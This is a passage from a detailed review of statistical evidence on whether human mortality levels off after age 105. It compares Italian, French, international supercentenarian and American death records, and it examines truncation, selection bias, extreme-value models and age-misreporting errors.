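| 107 | 946 | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.37 | 2,472 | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.02 |
| 108 | 415 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.45 | 1,210 | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.32 |
| 109 | 198 | 0 | 1 | 550 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 88 | 0 | 1 | 240 | 0 | 1 |

As the starting age rises, the estimated slope falls, as it would if there were a real plateau. But the sample also shrinks by about half with each added year, which makes a slope harder to detect. Above 108, the Italian standard error is so large that the ordinary Gompertz slope of 0.087 is only about one and a half standard errors from the estimate. On their own, the Italian data above 108 are compatible with both a flat hazard and one that keeps rising at the ordinary rate. The French file is large enough to exclude the ordinary slope from age 108, by more than three standard errors.

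Statisticians usually pick the lowest starting age above which the estimates stop changing. This is sensible for fitting a tail, but risky for finding the age at which a plateau begins. A hazard that kept rising gently would also appear to level off at whatever age the data became too sparse to show the rise.

Camarda (2022), in *The curse of the plateau*, used simulated lifespans to examine this problem, so the true hazard was known and every age was correct. With samples of the size now available, only a Gompertz rise can be detected before age 110. After 110, the usual methods regularly select a plateau, however complicated the true curve is. He concludes that very little can be said with confidence about mortality at extreme ages. If he is right, the selection of a plateau past 110 is little evidence that mortality levels off, because almost any true curve would lead to the same result.

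Belzile and colleagues also ran power simulations, but they asked how often their test would reject unlimited lifespans if there really were a cap. For a cap at 130, it did so 32% of the time with the Italians over 108, 60% with the French over 108, and 88% when they combined both with international records of people over 110. They infer that a cap below about 130 is implausible. A Gompertz hazard puts no cap on lifespan, so this inference isn't evidence against it. Their combined procedure also had an 80% chance of detecting a γ of −0.065, which corresponds to a hazard that initially rises by about 4.5% a year. They call this strong evidence against a sharp increase after 108, but it doesn't rule out a slower one.

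Belzile and colleagues also offer another interpretation of the cohort effect. Among Italians born up to 1905, they find a roughly constant hazard from age 105. Those born from 1906 to 1910 had lower mortality at 105 and 106, but it then rose to the earlier group's level. Barbi and colleagues had assumed that later birth lowers the hazard by the same percentage at every age. If the advantage instead disappears by 107, the hazard for later cohorts rises at first, and the plateau may begin later for people born later. Belzile and colleagues say this is a possibility that future data could test.

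### The same method in France

Dang and colleagues fitted the Italian study's model, with its Gompertz baseline and terms for sex and year of birth, to French people born between 1883 and 1901. They chose these birth years because everyone born in them had died. They followed each person from 105 until death, so their data have neither the truncation nor the censoring of the Italian data. The slope differed significantly from zero in every version of the model, which with 3,789 deaths requires a slope of roughly 0.02 or more. Unlike the Italian study, theirs found no significant cohort effect. They concluded that there was no evidence of a plateau in France, and advised caution about generalising from either country.

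A larger French sample has since given a more precise estimate. Camarda, Meslé and colleagues (2024) analysed 14,467 deaths between 1978 and 2023 in *Mortality above age 105*. Their file contains only people who had died by the end of 2023, so the likelihood needs a further correction. For example, someone born in 1913 who died at 108.3 could have entered the file only by dying before 110.3. That death contributes f(108.3) divided by S(105) − S(110.3), the probability of dying between 105 and 110.3. The correction hardly matters for people born before 1909, since practically all of them had died by the end of 2023.

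The estimated slope was 0.050, with a 95% interval of 0.038 to 0.062. The Gompertz curve beat the constant hazard by 56 AIC points, whereas the models in the corresponding Italian comparisons differed by only one or two. Unlike in Italy, a cohort trend could not replace the slope. A constant hazard with terms for both sex and cohort was 61 points worse than a Gompertz hazard with a term for sex alone, and the cohort effect in the Gompertz models was very close to zero.

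ISTAT validated every Italian case. For the French database, Toussaint and Robine report in *IDL Metadata FRA* that all supporting checks below the highest ages relied on a random sample of 100 records, of which 99 passed. Errors in recorded ages could also explain a flat mortality curve, but the Italian curve is flatter than the French one even though the Italian data were checked more completely.

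The Italian slope is about two standard errors below the French slope when the model includes a cohort term, and only 1.4 standard errors below without it. France may really differ from Italy, but the gap could also be mostly due to chance and the choice of covariates.

Two analyses of French records found nearly the same rate of increase in mortality but reached different conclusions about a plateau. In *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021), co-written by Camarda, Alvarez, Villavicencio and colleagues estimated death rates in six-month steps without fitting a curve. The death rate of French women was 0.64 at 105 and about 0.8 at 110, an average rise of 4 to 5% per year of age. German and Belgian women showed a similar small increase. Alvarez and colleagues took this as support for a levelling-off, because no population showed a rapid increase and theoretical models predict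 a gradual approach to a plateau. Camarda and colleagues later fitted a rise of 5% per year of age to an updated French file and reported no evidence of a plateau.

### Men and women

Men make up 12% of the Italian sample and 9% of the larger French one, so the overall slopes mostly describe women. Adding a term for sex raises the French slope from 0.050 to 0.052 and leaves the Italian slope unchanged, at 0.029 without a cohort term and 0.013 with one.

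Men's level of mortality was clearly higher than women's in France, but not in Italy. The estimated hazard for Italian men was 3% above that for women, with an interval from 8% below to 16% above. In France it was 20% higher, with an interval of 13 to 28%. Belzile and colleagues found a larger gap among the French over 108, where men had a mean remaining life of 0.90 years and women 1.46. They suspected a false positive or bias in the ages, since only 94 men had reached that age and the 40 Italian men showed no disadvantage. The later French studies make a false positive less likely, because they find the male disadvantage from 105 onwards, in a sample with about 1,300 men.

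Few studies provide any evidence on the shape of the mortality curve for men alone. *Trajectoire de mortalité aux âges extrêmes de la vie*, a study of France, Belgium and Quebec, found that logistic curves, which bend towards a plateau, always fitted women best, while an exponential rise (the Gompertz law) more often fitted men. It suggests that the low number of surviving men could explain the difference. Small samples tend to favour the model with fewer parameters, which is the Gompertz law when the rival is a logistic curve with an extra parameter, but the plateau when the rival is a constant hazard, which has one parameter fewer.

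### Excluding a steep rise and showing a flat hazard

The disagreement looks different once we separately test the hypothesis that the hazard has stopped rising (a slope of zero) and the hypothesis that it keeps doubling every eight years (a slope of 0.087).

| Data and model | Slope | Approximate 95% interval | Excludes a flat hazard? | Excludes 0.087? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy from 105, cohort and sex terms | 0.013 | −0.020 to 0.046 | No | Yes |
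| Italy from 105, no such terms | 0.029 | 0.002 to 0.056 | Yes | Yes |
| Italy from 108 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.11 | No | No |
| France from 105 | 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.062 | Yes | Yes |
| France from 108 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.06 | No | Yes |

Barbi and colleagues claim that the hazard is flat or nearly flat from 105, and Belzile and colleagues claim that a flat hazard describes the data well from 108. Dang and colleagues reject a flat hazard from 105 in France, as do Camarda and colleagues. Alvarez and colleagues claim that the hazard does not rise rapidly, and they call the remaining slow rise a levelling-off. Yet every sample that starts at 105 rules out the ordinary Gompertz slope, including the French sample behind the claim that there is no plateau. A slope of 0.050 means that the hazard doubles every 14 years, so it grows at a little over half the rate of earlier adulthood.

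Neither model in the French comparison allows for a hazard whose growth is still slowing, but the gamma-Gompertz model does. In the version that Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter fitted to French-Canadian women, the hazard rises by 6.3% a year at age 105 and 5.5% at 110, close to the French estimate, and is still far below its plateau at those ages. The French data are good evidence against a plateau that begins at 105, but they are little evidence for or against one that begins at 115.

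## Supercentenarians in the International Database on Longevity

The Italian file contains only 88 people past 110, and the French file about 240. To study the hazard at higher ages, demographers pool data on supercentenarians from many countries in the International Database on Longevity (IDL). Two teams analysed the same early version of the database. One found that the hazard is flat after 110, but the other found that it keeps rising according to the Gompertz law.

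### Finding everyone who reached 110

The International Database on Longevity began in 2000, and INED, the French demographic institute, now maintains it. INED's *An international database for exploring human longevity* gives the database's total as 18,959 people. They come from the United States, Japan, Quebec and ten European countries, and most of them died between the ages of 105 and 109.

The database is meant for estimating death rates, so a person's chance of being in it must not depend on the age they reached. Cournil, Robine and colleagues (2010), in *The International Database on Longevity*, explain that newspapers are a poor source because they report on a country's oldest resident but rarely on someone who died a month after turning 110. The compilers therefore started from official lists of deaths or residents and then checked each supercentenarian's age. For the higher of two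 validation levels, they required proof of death and a document from early life, such as a birth record, a baptism record or an early census entry. Jdanov (2021) cautions that validation methods still differ between countries.

*Emergence of supercentenarians in low mortality countries* (Robine and Vaupel, 2001) shows how much the source of the data matters. It compares 159 deaths from nine countries with complete lists of supercentenarians with 62 deaths from countries without them. In the complete lists, 52% had died at 110 and 3% had reached 115, compared with 24% and 13% in the incomplete ones. Robine and Vaupel attributed the difference to both missing "young" supercentenarians and false ages. Taken at face value, the incomplete lists imply an apparent steep rise in the annual hazard, from 0.28 in the year after the 110th birthday to an average of 0.44 over the next four years, while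 the complete lists give 0.73 and 0.68 for the same periods.

Even a complete list of deaths covers only certain years. The early IDL files ran from 1968 to 2006 for England and Wales, from 1987 to 2003 for France, from 1980 to 2003 for the United States and from 1996 to 2005 for Japan. Each file excludes people who died before its first year or were still alive when its last year ended.

Growth in the number of supercentenarians also distorts the raw data. People who die at 113 this year turned 110 three years ago, when fewer people did, so deaths at higher ages are underrepresented. If the number reaching 110 grows at a rate g, a constant hazard h looks like h + g in the raw deaths. With numbers doubling every ten years, a true hazard of 0.70 would look like 0.77. The likelihood for truncated data, described earlier, removes this error if the researcher knows each country's window.

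### Flat from 110 to 114

Gampe (2010), in *Human mortality beyond age 110*, applied this correction to 637 people, of whom 341 were American and 64 were men. She divided the ages after 110 into quarter-year steps and estimated a separate hazard for each, without assuming a particular curve. Her algorithm uses provisional hazards to estimate how many people the windows probably excluded at each age. It adds these "ghosts" to the counts, re-estimates the hazards and repeats until the estimates converge.

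The hazard was about 0.7 up to age 114 and fluctuated wildly after that. Gampe concluded that the data beyond 114 were too sparse for reliable statements. The raw counts, which include a few people who were still alive, show how quickly the sample shrinks with age.

| Age | People who reached it | Last recorded at that age | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 637 | 324 | 51% |
| 111 | 313 | 167 | 53% |
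| 112 | 146 | 76 | 52% |
| 113 | 70 | 37 | 53% |
| 114 | 33 | 23 | 70% |
| 115 | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The higher shares at 114 and 115 come from very few people, and the windows exaggerate them by leaving out the longest lives. Gampe did not report a test of whether the hazard rises. By the earlier power formula, 637 deaths give a standard error of about 0.028 for the slope, so her sample was probably large enough to detect the ordinary Gompertz slope of 0.087 but not a slope half as steep.

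In *Exceptional Lifespans* (2021), Gampe repeated the analysis with 1,219 supercentenarians. A constant hazard closely matched the flexible estimates for the United States (0.72) and Europe (0.80). The match was less clear for Japan, where the estimate of 0.59 came from only 160 people. The Japanese figure is more than three standard errors below the European one, so even if there is a plateau, its level may differ between populations.

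### A rising curve from the same records

Gavrilova, Gavrilov and Krut'ko (2017), in *Mortality Trajectories at Exceptionally High Ages*, reanalysed the database that Gampe used in 2010. They concentrated on 401 people born between 1884 and 1894 because these cohorts had the most cases and so were probably the most complete. They considered earlier cohorts' records less reliable. Because the last death in the database was in 2007, they treated everyone born before 1895 as dead and made no correction for truncation.

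| Group | Gompertz slope | 95% interval | Model preferred by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1884–1894 | 0.163 | 0.047 to 0.279 | Gompertz |
| Born 1884–1894 in the United States | 0.204 | 0.071 to 0.337 | Gompertz |
| Born 1884–1894, quarter-year steps | 0.214 | 0.073 to 0.355 | Gompertz |
| Born before 1885 | 0.018 | −0.072 to 0.108 | Constant hazard |

A slope of 0.163 would double the hazard about every four years, twice as fast as in earlier adulthood. The interval includes the ordinary slope, and Gavrilova and colleagues concluded that mortality after 110 follows the Gompertz law. They accepted that mortality may be flat for people born before 1885, though the interval for that group also includes the ordinary slope. They also criticised Gampe for judging flatness by eye, from graphs on which a moderate rise is hard to see. The criticism was fair, because she had reported no test.

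A reply in *Exceptional Lifespans* first objected to the choice of birth cohorts. The 400 people in the chosen cohorts who were known to have died all died between the ages of 110 and 115. Starting with births in 1880 would have added 115 people, one of whom lived to 119. Starting in 1875 would have brought the total to 601 and included people who died at 117, 119 and 122.

The critics' second objection concerned how the rates were calculated. Gavrilova and colleagues used the formula q/(1 − q/2), where q is the share of people who die within the year. At the highest age in any closed list, everyone dies, so q is 1 and the rate is 2, whatever the true hazard. With quarter-year steps, the last annual rate is 8. Only three of the 401 people had reached 115, but this artificial value helped to pull the curve upwards. When the critics dropped the ages above 113.5, which only 26 people had passed,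 the quarter-year slope fell from 0.214 to 0.063 and was no longer significant (p = 0.139). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the remaining data are compatible with both a flat hazard and the ordinary Gompertz slope. The critics were right that Gavrilova and colleagues had not proved a rise, and they claimed no more than that.

### How selection by lifespan creates a rise

Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.7 and 1,000 people reach 110. About 15 will live to 116. Now suppose a researcher keeps only the people who died before 116.

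| Age | Alive, everyone | Die within a year | Alive, after selection | Die within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,000 | 50% | 985 | 51% |
| 111 | 497 | 50% | 482 | 52% |
| 112 | 247 | 50% | 232 | 54% |
| 113 | 122 | 50% | 107 | 57% |
| 114 | 61 | 50% | 46 | 67% |
| 115 | 30 | 50% | 15 | 100% |

The selection removes the same 15 people from every row. They are a tiny share of those alive at 110 but half of those alive at 115. The deaths before 116 stay in the data while the number of people at risk shrinks, so the death rate appears to climb. For a cutoff L years after 110, the apparent hazard at x years after 110 is

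h / (1 − exp(−h(L − x))),

which goes to infinity as x approaches L. If we calculate yearly rates from the selected group as Gavrilova and colleagues did, and weight them by person-years, the best-fitting Gompertz slope is about 0.1. The true slope is zero.

Choosing people by year of birth causes this bias only if the researcher picks the years after seeing how long people lived, or if the collection window closes before everyone born in those years has died. The second problem clearly affected the 401 cases. The American file, which supplied 145 of them, closed in mid-2003, so an American born in 1889 could be included only if they died before about age 114. Gavrilova and colleagues tested for truncation by dropping people born from 1892 to 1894, and the Gompertz curve still fitted better. But Cournil and colleagues list no American cases born after 1889, so this test removed no Americans.

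At a constant hazard of 0.7, about six of the 401 people should have lived past 116, and the data include none. That would be good evidence of a rising hazard if researchers had followed everyone until death. But the windows would have missed many such people, so their absence is only weak evidence.

Gavrilova and colleagues also found a rising hazard in the Gerontology Research Group's list, but this is weak support because that list may over-represent the very oldest. Missing deaths at 110 can also make the hazard appear to rise, as the incomplete lists from 2001 showed.

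Belzile and colleagues point out that even carefully restricting the data to extinct cohorts leaves some hidden truncation, because researchers include a birth year only after learning that nobody born in it outlived the study. Researchers therefore still need to correct the likelihood for truncation.

### Country by country from age 105

Later versions of the database added semi-supercentenarians, which allowed comparisons between countries. Alvarez and colleagues estimated hazards in eight populations from more than 13,000 records. After correcting for each country's window, they found hazards mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 in all eight, which they called a regularity of long-lived populations.

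The agreement between countries is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because France supplied about three quarters of the records, while Denmark, Quebec, Austria and Norway had only 200 to 400 each. Analyses of samples that small would usually fail to detect even the ordinary Gompertz slope. Only France had enough men to estimate male hazard. The estimates stop at age 113 because too few people lived longer. Of 8,990 French women who reached 105, 18 reached 113.

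The records for England and Wales fit a plateau less well. Belzile and colleagues tested a constant hazard against a Gompertz curve for 510 people there who had reached 108, and rejected the constant hazard (p = 0.004). The p-value was 0.20 for the 225 people who had reached 109 and 0.07 for the 85 who had reached 110. The hazard therefore seems to have risen after 108, and the samples at higher ages are too small to show whether it stopped rising.

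### A curve that allows for a maximum

To test for a maximum lifespan, which neither the Gompertz law nor a plateau allows for, statisticians use extreme-value theory, which they also apply to floods and storms. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow the generalised Pareto distribution, the model that Belzile and colleagues fitted to the Italian data. Its hazard at x years past the starting age is

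h(x) = 1/(σ + ξx),

with the shape parameter now written ξ instead of γ. A ξ of zero gives a plateau, and a negative ξ gives a maximum lifespan of u − σ/ξ, where u is the starting age. With a starting age of 110 and σ = 1.4, a ξ of −0.1 would put the maximum at 124 and a ξ of −0.03 would put it at about 157.

Rootzén and Zholud fitted this distribution to 566 supercentenarians from the database. They estimated ξ at −0.03, with a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.06, and could not reject a plateau (p = 0.21). They found no significant differences between men and women or between regions. When they ignored truncation in the Japanese data, the model gave a maximum lifespan of 116 years, which disappeared when they accounted for the truncation.

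The title "Human life is unlimited – but short" is stronger than the estimate justifies. The growth rate of the hazard at 110 is −ξ/σ, so the lower end of the paper's interval for ξ corresponds to a rise of about 9% a year, as steep as under the ordinary Gompertz law. The data are compatible with a plateau, but they also only just allow continued exponential growth and a maximum lifespan.

Jeanne Calment, a French woman who died in 1997 at 122, has the longest documented life. Rootzén and Zholud calculate that if the hazard is constant, the chance that someone in a sample of 566 would live that long is 5%. If the hazard were 0.7 at 110 and kept doubling every eight years, the chance would be about 1 in 12,000. Her life is therefore further evidence for a plateau, provided that her recorded age is right. Rootzén and Zholud also found that the data fit a plateau without her.

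### A finite limit from Dutch deaths

Einmahl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. According to Belzile and colleagues, the study covered about 285,000 Dutch residents who died between 1986 and 2015 at 92 or older, and found a finite upper limit to lifespan for both sexes. Einmahl and colleagues grouped people by year of death and did not correct for truncation. The ages came from a population register, but nobody had validated them individually.

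The more serious problem is that 97% of these people had died by the end of their 102nd year. The hazard is clearly rising at those ages, and the generalised Pareto distribution can represent a rising hazard only with a negative ξ, which implies a maximum lifespan. It would imply one even if the Gompertz law held at every age and no maximum existed. Matching the level and slope of the two hazards at the starting age u requires ξ = −b/h(u), where b is the Gompertz slope, and always puts the false maximum 1/b above u. With b = 0.087, that is 11.5 years, so a match at 95 would put the limit at 106.5 and a match at 105 would put it at 116.5. Real fits cover a range of ages and must place the limit above the age of the oldest person in the data, so their limits are higher, but they also rise with the starting age.

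Belzile and colleagues refitted the Dutch data to account for truncation. As they raised the starting age, the estimate of ξ rose steadily from negative values towards zero. A model with a single ξ did not fit the data from age 98 or from age 101, but it fitted acceptably from age 104 (p = 0.49). Above 107 the estimates appeared to be positive, which would mean that lifespan has no maximum. Einmahl and colleagues' limit is therefore mostly an extrapolation from people who died around 100.

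Correcting for truncation does not solve this problem. Hanayama and Sibuya accounted for how the Japanese data were collected and still found a lifespan limit of 123 years, using data on people aged 100 and over. Belzile and colleagues also object that the rise in mortality between ages 100 and 105 may hide a later plateau.

### Why the record has stalled

Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in 2016 that the human lifespan has reached its limit. They pooled IDL records from four countries and plotted the highest age at death in each year, which rose until about 1995 and then fell. They added that the average age at death of supercentenarians had not increased since 1968.

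Rootzén and Zholud attribute the fall to differences in the years each country's records cover. Because of these differences, the number of supercentenarian deaths in the pooled data ranges from none to 42 a year. The highest age rises and falls with that number, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally old. Under a constant hazard h, the expected highest age among n supercentenarians is 110 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/h. With their estimate of 1.35 years for 1/h, that gives about 113 for five deaths and 116 for 40. The countries' data, plotted separately, showed no change of trend around 1995.

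The average age at death is no better as evidence for a limit. If the hazard is the same at every age after 110 and does not change over the years, the average for supercentenarians will stay at about 111.4, even though there is no maximum. Jdanov also notes that the average for the early years comes from very few deaths and that the records for 2000 to 2006 were incomplete. In a later version of the database, the average generally rose between 1980 and 2007.

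Many more people now reach 110, but nobody has broken Calment's record since 1997. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, attribute this to when people were born. They fitted a Gompertz curve to deaths between ages 50 and 100 for each birth year in 19 countries, and calculated the age at which each curve reaches a hazard of 2/3. They assumed the hazard stays constant after that age.

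Mortality can improve in two ways in this model. Suppose one generation has a death rate of 0.3% at 50 and a slope of 0.095, so its hazard reaches 2/3 at 107. If the next generation has half the death rate at 50 and the same slope, its hazard reaches 2/3 at 114. McCarthy and Wang call this postponement. If the next generation has half the death rate at 50 but a slope of 0.107, its hazard still reaches 2/3 at 107. More people survive to old age, but their deaths bunch up below the same age, which is called compression.

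McCarthy and Wang found mostly compression among people born before 1900. Among Swedish men, the age at which the hazard reaches 2/3 barely changed over two centuries of births. For people born between about 1910 and 1950, they project postponement of up to ten years, depending on the country. On this account, the record has stalled because anyone who could have reached 122 by 2021 was born before 1900, too early for the postponement, and it could rise substantially by 2060.

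This explanation weakens the argument for a limit, but it doesn't support a plateau, because McCarthy and Wang assumed one. Raising the assumed plateau from 2/3 to 1 lowers their forecasts of the highest age in the United States by up to four years. The forecasts also depend on slopes estimated from younger people. Someone born in 1940 was still under 80 when the data ended, and the postponement would shrink if death rates in that generation rose unusually fast at later ages. McCarthy and Wang consider this unlikely because they found little or no precedent. When they tested their model on earlier Swedish data, its forecasts were reasonable but not perfect.

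## Wrong ages in the records

The estimates so far mostly assume that recorded ages are correct. A few wrong ages hardly matter at 70, when millions of people are alive, but so few people live past 105 that a handful wrongly recorded as that old can change the shape of the mortality curve.

### How rare errors take over

Suppose that half of the survivors die each year after age 100. Of 10,000 people who reach 100, about ten will reach 110 and about 0.3 will reach 115. If one centenarian in 10,000 is wrongly recorded as 110, there is one false 110-year-old for every ten true ones. If the same share is wrongly recorded as 115, false cases outnumber true ones by about three to one, because far fewer people reach that age.

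The share of false ages also grows as a group gets older. A 90-year-old whose papers give an age of 100 has the death rate of a 90-year-old, and so tends to outlive the real centenarians. People whose papers understate their age die sooner than others of the same recorded age. So even if overstated and understated ages are equally common at first, almost all the errors that remain are overstatements.

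The measured hazard is an average over everyone with the same recorded age. If a share q of them are really ten years younger, it is

(1 − q)·h(x) + q·h(x − 10).

When the hazard doubles every eight years, h(x − 10) is 42% of h(x), so the average falls further below the true curve as q rises. In the table below, the true hazard is 0.4 at age 100, and one in 1,000 people recorded as 100 is really 90.

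| Recorded age | True hazard at that age | Share of false cases | Measured hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 105 | 0.62 | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| 110 | 0.95 | 4% | 0.93 |
| 115 | 1.47 | 56% | 0.99 |
| 120 | 2.26 | 99.6% | 0.96 |

The true hazard more than doubles between ages 110 and 120, but the measured hazard barely rises. This plateau lasts only while the share of false ages is growing. Once nearly all the recorded ages are false, the measured hazard rises again, ten years behind the true hazard. Few datasets would show this second rise, because only about ten in a million of these centenarians would have a recorded age of 115 or more.

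### Newman's simulations and the Italian ages

Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, simulated this process. He started with a death rate that rose exponentially, then made the recorded ages of randomly chosen 50-year-olds ten years too high or too low. Error rates below 1 in 10,000 were enough to slow the apparent rise in the death rate, and to produce plateaus once he smoothed the results or grouped them into five-year bands. He also added errors to the records of French women born in 1875. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at age 50, people with exaggerated ages made up more than 13% of the recorded 100-year-olds.

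Newman then compared 280 populations in United Nations data, measuring how much more slowly mortality rose between ages 90 and 95 than between 50 and 55. The slowdown was smaller where registration of births and deaths was more complete. A model based on registration, infant mortality and continent accounted for 57% of the variation. His discussion gives 80%, but that figure is the correlation. The result suggests that errors contribute to the slowdown, though countries with poor records also differ in wealth and health. The comparison also concerns people in their early nineties, while the dispute over the plateau is about people past 105. Newman concludes that human ageing does not slow down and that longevity has a finite limit. The limit doesn't follow from his results, since the Gompertz law has no maximum age.

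Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, applied the argument to the Italian study. He extended the line that Barbi and colleagues had fitted to ages 65 to 80 and added errors of five and ten years. Error rates below 1 in 500 produced a plateau much like the Italian one. For comparison, he cites an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 in clinical trials where staff enter the data twice. He also doubts that checking documents catches such errors. Carrie White, an American once accepted as the world's oldest person, stayed in the records for 24 years before researchers found that her age was 102, not 116. A worker at a mental institution had made a clerical error that was copied into later documents.

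Wachter (2018), a co-author of the Italian study, replied to Newman in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*. On the line that Newman extended, only 64 in a million centenarians would reach 110. By Wachter's formula, 95% of recorded 110-year-olds would then be false if the error rate were 0.5%, and 80% if it were 0.1%. He considers this incredible, because ISTAT had individually validated the ages and held a copy of the birth entry for everyone past 110. Italian officials entered births in chronological order in bound volumes, one for each year in each municipality, so they could hardly have put a birth in the wrong decade by mistake.

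The reply is convincing for people past 110, and it doesn't depend on Newman's steep line. Suppose the recorded ages are right at 105, when the hazard is 0.645, and the true hazard then rises with the usual slope of 0.087. For the measured hazard to stay flat, validated records would need very high error rates, with 27% of the people recorded as 107 and 61% of those recorded as 110 actually being ten years younger.

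Wachter's argument from birth entries doesn't apply below 110, where most of the Italian data lie. Gavrilov and Gavrilova accept his point about the oldest people but are unsure of the quality of the data from 105 to 109, because Barbi and colleagues did not describe their checks in detail. They also note a dip in Italian mortality at exactly age 100, which they attribute to people in their nineties rounding their ages up. Smaller error rates could also matter at these ages. If 20% of the people recorded as 108 were really 98, a hazard rising at the usual rate would appear to rise about half as fast, which is within the Italian study's margin of error.

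Newman's other criticism of the Italian study concerns the gap between the early line and the late data. He fitted lines to 861 different age ranges, and the range of 65 to 80 produced the largest gap. The choice of range does not affect the slope after 105, which Barbi and colleagues estimated separately.

### American death records

Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2011), in *Mortality Measurement and Modeling Beyond Age 100*, used American records, which cover far more people than the Italian file, to test the effect of wrong ages. The records came from the Social Security Administration's Death Master File, a register of deaths that gives the month of birth and of death. They calculated the hazard month by month for each birth year. The file has no reliable check on age, so they compared people who had applied for a Social Security number in places where age reporting was probably poor, mainly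 the South, with those who applied elsewhere. The logarithm of the hazard followed a straighter line in the group with probably better age reporting. The line was also straighter for people born in 1891 than for those born in 1881.

They also used the ratio of women to men to find the age at which the records become unreliable. Men die at higher rates, so the ratio should keep rising with age. In the American records it rose until 106 or 107 and then fell, which suggests that the records beyond that age include too many men with false ages. This test can find errors even when a person's documents all agree. It works even if women exaggerate their ages as often as men, because the people wrongly included are younger, and younger groups contain a larger share of men.

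Gavrilova and Gavrilov therefore fitted their curves only to ages 88 to 106. The Gompertz law fit better than a logistic curve for eight of ten birth years. The selection scores of the two curves differed by thousands of points, whichever curve fit better, which suggests that the scores greatly overstated the certainty of each result. In *Mortality Trajectories at Extreme Old Ages*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2014) repeated the comparison separately for men and women born from 1890 to 1899, using two data sources, and the Gompertz law fit better every time.

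These comparisons are evidence against a sharp slowdown before 106, but not against a slight one. The logistic curve was the Kannisto model, whose hazard levels off at 1. When the hazard reaches 0.5, its growth rate has fallen by half in the Kannisto model, but by only a quarter in the gamma-Gompertz curve fitted to French-Canadian women. Gavrilova and Gavrilov say they cannot tell from their data which curve is right after 106.

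In *Mortality Analysis of 1898‐1902 Birth Cohort*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2018) checked 1,753 people one at a time against early censuses, draft cards and other sources. They could not confirm the ages of 12 to 21% of those who had died at 100, or of 29 to 36% of those who had died at 109 or later. They had expected the records of later birth years to be better than those of earlier ones, but found no improvement. Most of the doubtful ages were unconfirmed rather than disproved. At 109 and over, an earlier source contradicted the recorded age in only 5 to 14% of cases. The other doubtful cases were immigrants who had arrived as adults or people who did not appear in any source.

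They then removed doubtful records and recalculated the hazard.

| Age | Survivors before cleaning | Survivors after cleaning | Hazard before | Hazard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88,752 | 88,231 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 105 | 7,874 | 7,353 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 106 | 4,409 | 3,888 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 107 | 2,399 | 1,965 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 108 | 1,353 | 1,009 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 109 | 714 | 475 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
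| 110 | 385 | 251 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 111 | 172 | 114 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 112 | 90 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Between ages 100 and 106, the hazard rises by about 8% a year in the cleaned data, which is closer to the Gompertz law than the 6% before cleaning. After 106, the hazard in the cleaned data rises little further. A line fitted to the logarithms of the yearly hazards from 105 to 114, weighted by deaths, has a slope of about 0.03 before cleaning and 0.025 after, with a standard error of about 0.008. Cleaning raised mortality past 105 but did not make this slope steeper. The slope after cleaning is close to the Italian one without a cohort term (0.029) and far below the usual 0.087.

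Gavrilova and Gavrilov conclude instead that American mortality most likely follows the Gompertz law up to 108. They prefer monthly estimates, which give straighter lines. Even with these estimates, the rise in women's mortality tends to slow after 107. Men's mortality keeps rising to 110, but the cleaned data include only 97 men still alive at 108 and 17 at 110. In their 2019 paper, Gavrilov and Gavrilova present results only for people born in 1900 and report that keeping only confirmed ages turned a plateau into a rise.

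The cleaning may have produced some of this rise. It removed about a third of the people who had died at 109 or later but nobody who had died at 105, although Gavrilova and Gavrilov could not confirm 17 to 25% of the ages at 105. Removing late deaths raises the apparent hazard at earlier ages, as happened with selection by lifespan among supercentenarians. The number of deaths at 105 stayed at 3,465 while the number of people at risk fell, so the hazard went up. This correction is valid if the removed ages were false, but it adds a false rise if many of them were true. A stricter version, which also removed 18% of the deaths from 100 to 105, did not dramatically change the shape of the curve.

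### Where extreme ages are reported

After his work on simulated errors, Newman used United Nations data on 236 states and territories to argue in a 2024 preprint that clerical error and fraud may partly explain why some places are famous for long lives (Michigan Public, 2024). Malawi ranked among the top three for survival from the early eighties to 100 in every year from 1983 to 2011, despite very low life expectancy at birth. Such rankings are good evidence that some centenarian counts are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about the hazard in Italy or France, where researchers work from individual records.

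In a 2026 interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026), Newman says that at least 72% of Greek centenarian records were cases of pension fraud, in which relatives concealed a death to keep collecting the money. Such fraud inflates counts of living centenarians. It has less effect on studies that use only registered deaths, because unreported deaths aren't in their data. The Italian study's certificates of survival guarded against this fraud.

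Newman describes an error that is harder to detect, in which a younger sibling takes over the identity of an older one who has died. The documents are real and agree with one another, and the impostor knows the family history. Newman asks how demographers can call such errors rare if they cannot detect them, and he now thinks both sides of the debate about a limit to human lifespan have relied on worthless data.

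People who validate ages accept part of this criticism. LongeviQuest's *Previously validated but later disputed supercentenarian claims* (2024) acknowledges that claims to have passed 115 are common and mostly untrue, and that some supercentenarians' ages were disputed after validation. Fight Aging! agrees with Newman that errors become more common with age. It is confident that a few people live into their 110s, because researchers have examined individual cases thoroughly, but it is much less confident about survival statistics past 90.

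Newman is right that agreement between documents cannot prove a person's age. But even errors that nobody can detect in individual cases show up in population data, for example as the falling ratio of women to men in the American file. To flatten the mortality curve completely, such errors would have to be very common among the oldest people.

### What validation can settle

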